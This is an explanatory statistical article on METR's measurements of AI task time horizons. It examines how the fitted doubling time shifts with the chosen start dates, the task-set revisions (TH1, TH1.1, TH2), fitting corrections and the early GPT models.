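# How the doubling time of AI task horizons depends on the models and dates chosen

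## Time horizons and how a doubling time is fitted

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The best-known estimates, most of them for software work, come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The leading models in between lie close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, so the horizon has grown by a roughly constant factor each year. People usually describe this growth by its doubling time, which is how long the leading models' horizon takes to double.

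METR has published doubling times of 196 days for a trend line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The choice of starting year matters because forecasters extend these lines to estimate when AI systems will manage work that takes a person weeks or months.

METR first estimates a horizon for each model, then fits a line through the horizons by release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, point out in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that the first step does not use release dates. The choice of years therefore affects only the line.

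### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with tasks that have a clear test of success. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a human about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing graphics processor code to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that suits quantities that differ by multiples. Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts for a typical task. For 29% of the tasks in METR's set of January 2026, there was no usable human time, so an expert's estimate is used instead.

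Each AI model then works on the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its exchanges with the computer. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task and scored each run as a pass or a fail.

METR uses those passes and fails to estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes an S-shaped (logistic) curve, where the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. The same curve gives a horizon at 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but to double at nearly the same rate.

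A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that collects its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

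A model's horizon depends on which tasks METR includes, because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. METR has changed its task set twice. The original set, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and thirty hours, and 7 come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take between a second and half a minute, short enough to measure models from before 2023.

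In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its current trend line from 2019 is "stitched" together from TH1 values for those three models and TH1.1 values for later ones.

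The newest models soon exceeded what the larger set could measure as well, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. TH2 followed in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models. The new set includes much longer tasks than METR's earlier ones, and some with less sharply defined goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review.

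### From horizons to a doubling time

METR fits its trend to frontier models, those that had the longest measured horizon when they came out. The equation is

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

The base-2 logarithm of a horizon in minutes is the number of doublings needed to reach it from one minute. It is 0 for one minute, 1 for two minutes, 2 for four minutes and about 5.9 for an hour. If the date is in days, the slope b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time in days.

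In a year, a time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of n, where n is 365 divided by the doubling time in days. A doubling time of 196 days gives 1.86 doublings a year, a factor of about 3.6. At 131 days there are 2.79 doublings, a factor of about 7, and at 89 days there are 4.1, a factor of about 17. Over two years, a horizon of one hour would grow to 13 hours at the slowest of these rates, 48 hours at the middle one and 295 hours at the fastest.

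METR finds a and b by ordinary least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Distances on this chart are in doublings, so a horizon at twice the line's value counts as much as one at half of it, whether the model manages seconds or hours. Write xᵢ for the release date of model i and yᵢ for the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, with x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all models in the fit. The slope is

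b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The differences between the dates and their average add up to zero, so ȳ drops out of the sum. The slope is therefore a weighted sum of the log horizons, in which model i has the weight (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ (xⱼ − x̄)². A model from the middle of the period has a weight near zero, so its horizon barely affects the slope. The weights are largest in absolute value at the two ends, negative for the oldest models and positive for the newest. A higher horizon for an early model flattens the line and lengthens the doubling time, while a higher horizon for a late model steepens the line and shortens the doubling time.

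Take five invented models that come out a year apart.

| Release month | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/60 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | −1/120 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 36 | 16 | 4 | +1/120 |
| 48 | 64 | 6 | +1/60 |

The slope is the sum of each logarithm multiplied by its weight, which is 15/120, or one eighth of a doubling per month. The doubling time for all five models is therefore 8 months. A line fitted to only the first three models gives 12 months, and a line fitted to only the last three gives 6. The example has no measurement error, so the three figures differ only because the fits cover different dates.

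The 8-month line appears to fit well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) of 0.97. But in the invented history, the horizon doubled every 12 months at first and then every 6, never every 8. The line runs too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which is a sign that the doubling time changed.

A short window avoids mixing old growth with new, but the fitted doubling time depends more on each model. If the last model's time horizon were 128 minutes instead of 64, the doubling time for all five models would fall from 8 months to 7.1, and the one for the last three would fall from 6 months to 4.8. The last model has more weight in the shorter window, 1/24 instead of 1/60, because the formula's denominator is 288 for three models and 1,440 for five.

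The straight line also treats every doubling as an equal step, which Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Successive models crossing the flat range could therefore show rapid doublings without an equally rapid gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the plotted horizons grew exponentially.

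### What METR's confidence intervals cover

METR gives ranges with most of its estimates, which it computes by bootstrap resampling. It draws task families at random, with repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and redoes the fit on the result. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days around their original estimate of 207 days for the trend since 2019. METR says such intervals represent how likely one would be to get the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks.

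METR estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a single model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the uncertainty is greater near the top of the task set. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours.

Kwa and colleagues are nonetheless more confident in the slope than in any one horizon, because the errors are largely common to all models. A task set that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. If it raises them all by the same factor, the logarithm of each horizon rises by the same amount, which changes a in the equation but not b.

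That protection fails when an error affects only the newest models, which have the most weight. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Errors in the human times may work the same way. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in a noisy set are probably overestimates. By one method that METR tried, removing this noise could cut the horizons of the leading models by around 30%, though anything from no cut to 60% is possible. In the invented example, cutting only the last model's horizon by 30% would lengthen the doubling time of the last three models from 6 months to 6.9.

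METR's intervals leave out the noise in human task times, because the resampling treats each time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, using code written almost entirely by AI. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the newest models would look weaker than they are.

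This resampling does not vary the models or dates. If the five invented models were tested on unlimited tasks, the interval around each doubling time would shrink to zero, but the estimates would still be 12, 8 and 6 months.

### Three questions about the trend

Some of the disagreement over the doubling time arises because people use the same chart to answer different questions. A fit to the last few years estimates how fast the horizon has grown recently, but the short window makes it sensitive to single models. Testing whether growth is faster than it was before 2023 requires comparing two slopes, so a short doubling time since 2024 is not enough without a reliable figure for the earlier years. For growth to be still speeding up, the slope would have to keep rising within the recent period.

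The invented models show that growth can become faster without continuing to speed up. Their recent doubling time is 6 months, half the earlier one, but it is no longer shrinking because the last three models lie on a straight line.

Real data could have the same shape if growth changed pace for a single reason. The reason usually suggested is the arrival of reasoning models, language models that developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outcomes) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first in wide use, though Lee counts the full o1, released that December, as OpenAI's first. If reasoning models made the trend steeper once, forecasters should extend the recent slope unchanged. If the slope is still rising, even a doubling time of 89 days will be too long for forecasting the next few years. Reasoning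 models may also have lifted horizons in one jump, after which growth returned to its old rate. A fit across the jump would then show a steep slope that does not last.

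## METR's fits over different date ranges

METR has repeated its fits with starting years of 2019, 2023 and 2024 as it measured more models and changed its tasks. In each round, a later starting year has given a shorter doubling time. How much shorter depends on the task set and on the last model in the fit.

### The March 2025 paper and its revision

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The fit used the TH1 tasks and covered models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. For models released since 2023 they got 191 days, and for the 2024 models 104 days. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

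Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend since 2023 to check whether the long-run trend was an artefact of joining TH1's 66 very short tasks to longer ones. This fit left out both the short tasks and the early models. Its growth rate was within 11% of the long-run rate, and they concluded that the two trends agreed.

Early versions of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) contain the "within 11%" comparison. A later version, which adds "Software" to the title, puts the 2023–2025 rate about 20% above the long-run rate.

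| Window | Tasks | March 2025 version (days) | Later version (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | TH1 | 212 [171, 249] | 207 [166, 240] |
| 2023–2025 | TH1 without the 66 shortest | 191 | roughly 170 (given as "about 20% faster") |
| 2024 models | TH1 | 104 | 143 |

The most important new data point in the later version is o3. OpenAI released it in April 2025, a month after the paper first came out. Its horizon was nearly twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only seven weeks earlier. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lies above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

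Adding o3 shortened the long-run doubling time by only five days, as expected for a fit with a dozen frontier models spread over six years. A fit since 2023 has fewer models and a shorter span of dates, so o3 has more weight in it. This is the most likely reason the gap between the two rates grew from 11% to 20%.

Kwa and colleagues still say the trends agree in the later version. A 20% gap is small compared with the intervals, but it matters for forecasts. After five years, a horizon growing 20% faster than the 207-day rate would be about 3.4 times as long as one growing at that rate.

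The doubling time for the 2024 models moved in the opposite direction, from 104 days to 143, although the window and the task set were nominally the same. Kwa and colleagues say they have little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it includes only seven frontier models. The change of more than a month between two versions of the same paper supports their caution.

METR also measured a much faster trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems from public software projects. From late 2023 through 2024, the horizon on those problems doubled about every 70 days. But the task lengths were estimates by human annotators, who underestimated how long the easiest problems would take METR's contractors. That makes the weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth too steep.

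The choice of date range strongly affected the paper's forecast of when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029, while extending the 2024–2025 trend put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

Kwa and colleagues also found that an exponential fitted the trend much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. They fitted each curve to models released over the whole period from 2019 to March 2025, which ended before METR had measured any of the models that now make up most of the recent trend.

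### The January 2026 fits

When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for all three windows on the old and new tasks. The newest model in these fits was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

| Window | TH1 (days) | TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All years since 2019 | 195.8 [162, 223] | 196.5 (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 [129, 211] | 130.8 [107, 161] |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

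Each model has the same TH1 horizon in every date range, so the fall in the TH1 column from 196 days to 109 comes entirely from changing the starting date. Horizons grow by a factor of 3.6 per year with a doubling time of 196 days, and by a factor of 10 with one of 109 days.

METR gives no interval for either of its fits to models released since 2024. It counts 17 frontier models on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1. Excluding the three models from before 2023 and the two versions of GPT-4 released in 2023 leaves at most 12 models for the fit with a 108.9-day doubling time and 9 for the fit with an 88.6-day doubling time.

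METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1 than under TH1. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate about 26% higher. The new doubling time of 130.8 days is just inside the TH1 interval, whose lower end is 129 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks. Their estimates should therefore be closer together than the interval implies, which makes the agreement weaker than it looks. METR's explanation for the difference is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

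*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 LessWrong post, presents the January update as confirming the 2025 remark about faster growth, which was based on six data points. The update did add evidence, because METR had since measured GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the doubling time in the TH1 fit since 2024 stayed near 109 days with both included. But the 2024 models were also in the earlier fit, and remeasuring them on mostly the same tasks does not independently test how fast horizons grew that year.

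### The flat stretch in 2023 and early 2024

Much of the difference between the windows on TH1.1 comes from a period when the frontier time horizon barely increased. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3.6 minutes for the version OpenAI released that November. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 8 minutes by November. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and METR measured GPT-4o, from May 2024, at about 5 minutes on the new tasks, so the frontier horizon rose by only about half a doubling in 14 months.

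Nine months later, in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, twelve times that of GPT-4o, which amounts to a doubling every 80 days. The doubling time then rose to about 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes.

A fit since 2023 includes the whole flat stretch, which takes up more than 40% of the time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fit since 2024 starts from almost the same low level but leaves out most of the flat stretch, so it covers nearly the same number of doublings in far fewer days.

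A straight line fits this history poorly. A line fitted to seven of the frontier models on TH1.1, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, gives a horizon of about 15 minutes at GPT-4o's release date, three times the measured value. At the original GPT-4's release date it gives 1.5 minutes, less than half the measured value.

The flat stretch has little effect on the fit since 2019. The average release date in that fit falls in the second half of 2023, close to when the GPT-4 models came out, so they have almost no weight in the slope. In a fit that starts in 2023, the original GPT-4 has more weight than any other model. This helps explain why the new task set changed METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 35 days and its estimate since 2019 by less than one day. However, METR says the stitched trend since 2019 is slightly less linear than the TH1 trend.

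There are reasons to doubt that ability stood still in 2023 and then rose sharply. On the older TH1 tasks, the two GPT-4 versions had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which would mean slow growth, with a doubling in about a year. The fast growth that followed is also uncertain, because 2.6 of the 3.6 doublings between 5 and 60 minutes came below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length.

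### Doubling times for eight starting dates

METR's published horizons are enough to test starting dates other than the three it uses. The calculation below uses METR's TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are 2, 9 and 36 seconds. The later values come from TH1.1:

- GPT-4, March 2023: 3.5 minutes
- GPT-4, November 2023: 3.6 minutes
- GPT-4o: 5 minutes
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 60 minutes
- o3: 121 minutes
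- GPT-5: 214 minutes
- Claude Opus 4.5: 320 minutes

Each row of the table shows the result of fitting a least-squares line to the named model and every later one. The last column adds Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with a time horizon of 12 hours.

| First model in the fit | Doubling time through Opus 4.5 (days) | Doubling time through Opus 4.6 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 190 | 182 |
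| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 | 167 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 145 | 139 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 131 | 125 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 104 | 102 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 90 | 91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 120 | 109 |
| o3, April 2025 | 158 | 122 |

METR's fits include four more frontier models than this calculation and use unrounded horizons, but the results are close. METR's doubling times are 196.5, 130.8 and 88.6 days, compared with 190, 131 and 90 days here.

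The doubling time shortens with each later start date until 2024, then lengthens. Moving the start date from March to November 2023 shortens it by 27 days, although the two GPT-4 versions had almost the same horizon. The fits that start in 2025 exclude the jump in horizon from 5 to 60 minutes, so they show slower growth.

METR's window since 2024 therefore starts close to the date that gives the fastest growth. METR did not pick that date to suit the later models, since Kwa and colleagues had already singled out 2024 in March 2025, before METR had measured o3, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Still, a forecaster who extends the 89-day trend assumes that the fast growth of 2024 and early 2025 will continue.

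The fits that start in 2025 are too sensitive to individual models to show that growth has slowed. The fit from o3 onwards has only three models without Claude Opus 4.6, and adding it cuts the doubling time from 158 days to 122. The same addition changes the doubling time from GPT-4o onwards by only a day, because Claude Opus 4.6 lies close to that fit's line.

Even that fit is less certain than its stability suggests. It includes five models through Claude Opus 4.5, and their scatter around the line implies a 95% range of about 68 to 133 days for the doubling time. The upper end of that range is about the same as METR's doubling time since 2023. Using METR's larger set of models would probably narrow the range.

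METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026, after the January fits, but the correction affects the doubling time less than the starting date does. If it cut the time horizons of all four 2025 models by the full 20% and left the earlier ones unchanged, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to 139 in the fit from March 2023, and from 90 days to about 95 in the fit from May 2024. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also warns more generally that the results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the leading models approach the limits of the task set.

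### The November 2026 fit

METR's latest doubling time is reportedly about 3.6 months (110 days), which would mean the horizon grows about tenfold a year. It comes from evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026, and it covers TH1.1 and TH2 tasks together.

METR needed longer tasks to extend the trend. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. By May 2026 the strongest model on METR's chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the 16-hour limit of TH1.1.

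A doubling time of 110 days would mean faster growth than the January figure of 131 days if the new fit starts in 2023, but slower growth than the 89-day figure if it starts in 2024. It is also close to the 109 days in the table above for models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review report does not give the starting date, the models in the fit or any robustness checks, so it is unclear which comparison is right.

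The same summary describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but that plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. Four months is close to the fit since 2023 on TH1.1, which METR published ten months later. Starting from four months instead of seven makes the new figure look like a slight speed-up rather than a near doubling of the pace.

Joining two task sets also introduces an error that a longer window cannot remove. The newest models have the most weight in the slope, and measuring them requires TH2's long tasks. If TH2 tasks are easier or harder for AI than TH1.1 tasks of the same recorded length, the difference will look like a change in growth. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by 20 days, even though the two sets shared most of their tasks. TH2 differs more from TH1.1 than TH1.1 did from TH1.

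The exponential trend applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. METR found that models performed much worse on work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. On evaluation design, METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

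Those grades show improvement, but they do not translate into a task length, so they cannot provide a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

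## Models from before 2023 and the effect of re-measuring

METR's trend since 2019 depends heavily on the only three models in the fit from before 2023, all made by OpenAI: GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020) and GPT-3.5 (March 2022). Among the ten frontier models in the table of starting dates above, GPT-2 accounts for 41% of the denominator in the slope formula, and the three together for 64%.

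METR measured these three models on a different kind of task from the ones that determine recent models' horizons, and it did not re-measure them when it changed its task set.

### How METR measured the three models

Kwa and colleagues first fitted the trend using only models from 2023 and 2024 and only the longer tasks. The result was so sensitive to the choice of years that they extended the data back to 2019.

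METR wrote TH1's very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. In some, the model makes a choice, such as which of four files most likely contains a password or which team should look into an alert. In others, it completes a single word of code or does simple arithmetic. The task writers produced 71 of these tasks without seeing how any model performed, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

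METR got the human times for the short tasks by timing its own staff in a web app built for the purpose. The usual set-up for timing contractors adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would be too large an error for a two-second task. Timing started after the general instructions and stopped when the person answered.

The longer tasks include more overhead. METR reviewed 50 recordings of contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If that overhead makes the easier long tasks look harder than they are, GPT-4's horizon is overstated relative to GPT-2's, and so is the growth rate between the two.

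METR used substitutes for two of the three models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI no longer offered the originals. It tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the early points are too high and the estimated doubling time is too long.

On the short tasks, the models answered a simple prompt that included examples. The longer tasks require a model to issue commands through a scaffold, and GPT-2 cannot take in enough text at once to use one, so METR gave it a score of zero on all of them. GPT-3's stand-in also scored zero, partly because it could not work the tools. In one run, it kept typing commands in the wrong format even after a reminder of the right one. Kwa and colleagues report that removing GPT-2's assumed zeros has a negligible effect.

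| Model | Success on the 66 short tasks | Success on HCAST tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (stand-in) | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 98% | 23% |

METR's set has few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes long. GPT-3.5 passed almost all the shorter tasks and failed almost all the longer ones, so its results fit almost any horizon in that gap. Its published horizon of 36 seconds depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

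Guessing inflates GPT-2's score. A model that picks at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and METR's curve does not correct for this. On a test made up of such questions, a model that scored 40% would know about one answer in five. A correction would lower GPT-2's horizon and shorten the early doubling time, though Kwa and colleagues judge that this would not meaningfully affect their results.

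### Joining the old values to the new ones

For TH1.1, METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It also moved its testing from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in Inspect would have required significant changes to the scaffold, so METR kept their TH1 horizons in the stitched trend.

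A new measurement might not have changed the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 much. TH1.1 still has 66 of the very short tasks, and all 73 tasks that METR added come from HCAST, where GPT-3 scored zero. The two models would mostly have faced the same tasks as before, plus more long tasks that they would probably have failed. GPT-3.5's horizon is harder to predict, because any new task in the gap could move it.

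The stitched trend's doubling time is within a day of the TH1 figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fits use the same values for the three models that most influence the slope. The late end of the trend also hardly changed. Re-measuring raised Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by 11%, or about 0.15 of a doubling, while the total increase since GPT-2 is about 13 doublings.

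The changes in between make the line fit less well. For the ten models used above, R² falls from 0.98 with TH1 values to 0.94 with stitched ones. At GPT-4o's release date, the stitched line gives a horizon of about 20 minutes, four times the measured 5 minutes. The TH1 line gives 21 minutes, which is a smaller miss because GPT-4o's horizon on TH1 was 9 minutes.

### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

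The new task set lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions and raised those of every later model in METR's comparison table.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
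| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are unremarkable individually. The TH1 interval for the March 2023 GPT-4 was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, which includes the re-measured value of 3.5. But a harder or easier task set would have moved all the models' horizons in the same direction. Instead, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which steepens the trend line.

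Some of the fall may come from the new software. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and the old software, Vivaria. Changing only the software cut it to 6.0 minutes, changing only the tasks cut it to about 6, and changing both cut it to about 5. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, but that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes overall.

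METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks under Vivaria because OpenAI was about to withdraw it. Its 3.5-minute time horizon might have been lower under Inspect.

GPT-4's re-measured horizon changes the growth rate both before and after its release. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings in horizon. GPT-4 came out 1,489 days after GPT-2. If GPT-2's horizon is 2.4 seconds, which rounds to the published 2, GPT-4's horizon is 7.08 doublings higher on TH1 and 6.45 higher on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after GPT-4, and its horizon is 5.74 doublings higher than GPT-4's on TH1 and 6.51 higher on TH1.1.

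| Period | Doubling time with TH1 values | Doubling time with TH1.1 values from GPT-4 on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 210 days | 231 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 days | 151 days |

On TH1, growth after GPT-4 was 22% faster than growth before it. With the re-measured values, it was 52% faster. Re-measuring lowered GPT-4's horizon, which accounts for all of the decrease in estimated growth before GPT-4 and about four fifths of the increase after it.

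Whether the wider gap is real depends on what GPT-2's horizon would have been on TH1.1. If the new tasks lower every weak model's horizon by a third, GPT-2's would have fallen along with GPT-4's. The doubling time for the first period would then still be 210 days, and the 231 days would be an artefact of combining TH1 and TH1.1 measurements. If GPT-2's horizon would not have changed, as the unchanged number of short tasks suggests, 231 days is the better estimate. Even the smaller gap, 210 days against 151, is wider than the gap on TH1.

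GPT-4's horizon on TH1.1 is uncertain, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. If it were 6.9 minutes and the other models' horizons were unchanged, the doubling time would be 200 days before GPT-4 and 178 days after. If it were 1.6 minutes, the doubling times would be 280 and 129 days. The doubling time after GPT-4 probably varies less than this, because GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 share a task set and their errors tend to go in the same direction. Shared errors reduce the uncertainty less for the earlier doubling time, because GPT-2's horizon comes almost entirely from tasks that were trivial for GPT-4.

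### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made every success curve slightly too shallow. The cause was a penalty that grew with the square of a curve's steepness, β. Such penalties, called regularization, keep estimates from becoming extreme.

A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of its data come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through them reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the data come from tasks longer than its horizon, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, as METR found when it compared the two versions.

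The correction lowers the horizons of the latest models and raises those of the earliest, so the doubling time gets longer. If the horizons of all four 2025 models in the ten-model fit fell by the full 20% and the others did not change, the doubling time since 2019 would rise from 190 days to 196. If the horizons of the three early models also rose by 20%, it would be 201 days. The 20% rise is only an illustration, because METR's published comparison of curve fits starts with GPT-4 and leaves out the early models.

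The correction does little to narrow the gap between early and late growth. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4 from 151 days to 159. But the correction probably raises GPT-2's horizon by more than GPT-4's, because GPT-2 is weaker, and this slows the early growth too. If GPT-2's horizon rises by 20% and GPT-4's doesn't change, the early doubling time goes from 231 days to 241, and later growth is still about 50% faster.

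The correction did not remove a related weakness in METR's curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitted curve becomes shallower to account for these failures. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. No other model's horizon fell substantially, and METR attributes the difference to Claude Opus 4.6 being closest to the limit of the task set.

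Leaving out the 66 shortest tasks has a smaller effect, changing horizons by less than 10%. The two ends of the stitched trend therefore rest on almost separate sets of tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were measured on tasks that take seconds, and the newest models mainly on tasks that take minutes or hours.

### Whether the early models belong in the fit

In a METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, argues that the important result was the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and not the exact horizon of any model. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a one-month horizon in about 4.8 years, starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and doubling every 218 days. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

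Kwa concedes that the very short tasks are lower in quality than some existing benchmarks, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. He says this does not matter because the slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds.

In the ten-model stitched fit of the trend since 2019, the doubling time is 174 days if GPT-2's task horizon is set at 0.5 seconds and 196 days if it is set at 3 seconds. Both estimates are within METR's interval of 162 to 223 days.

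The same range leaves the average doubling time fairly stable but makes it hard to measure how much growth has sped up. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, using GPT-4's new value, the doubling time is 171 days if GPT-2 starts at 0.5 seconds and 243 days if it starts at 3. Growth after GPT-4, at 151 days, would be only 13% faster than before in the first case and about 60% faster in the second. Fitting a line through all four models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 still gives a range of 185 to 255 days.

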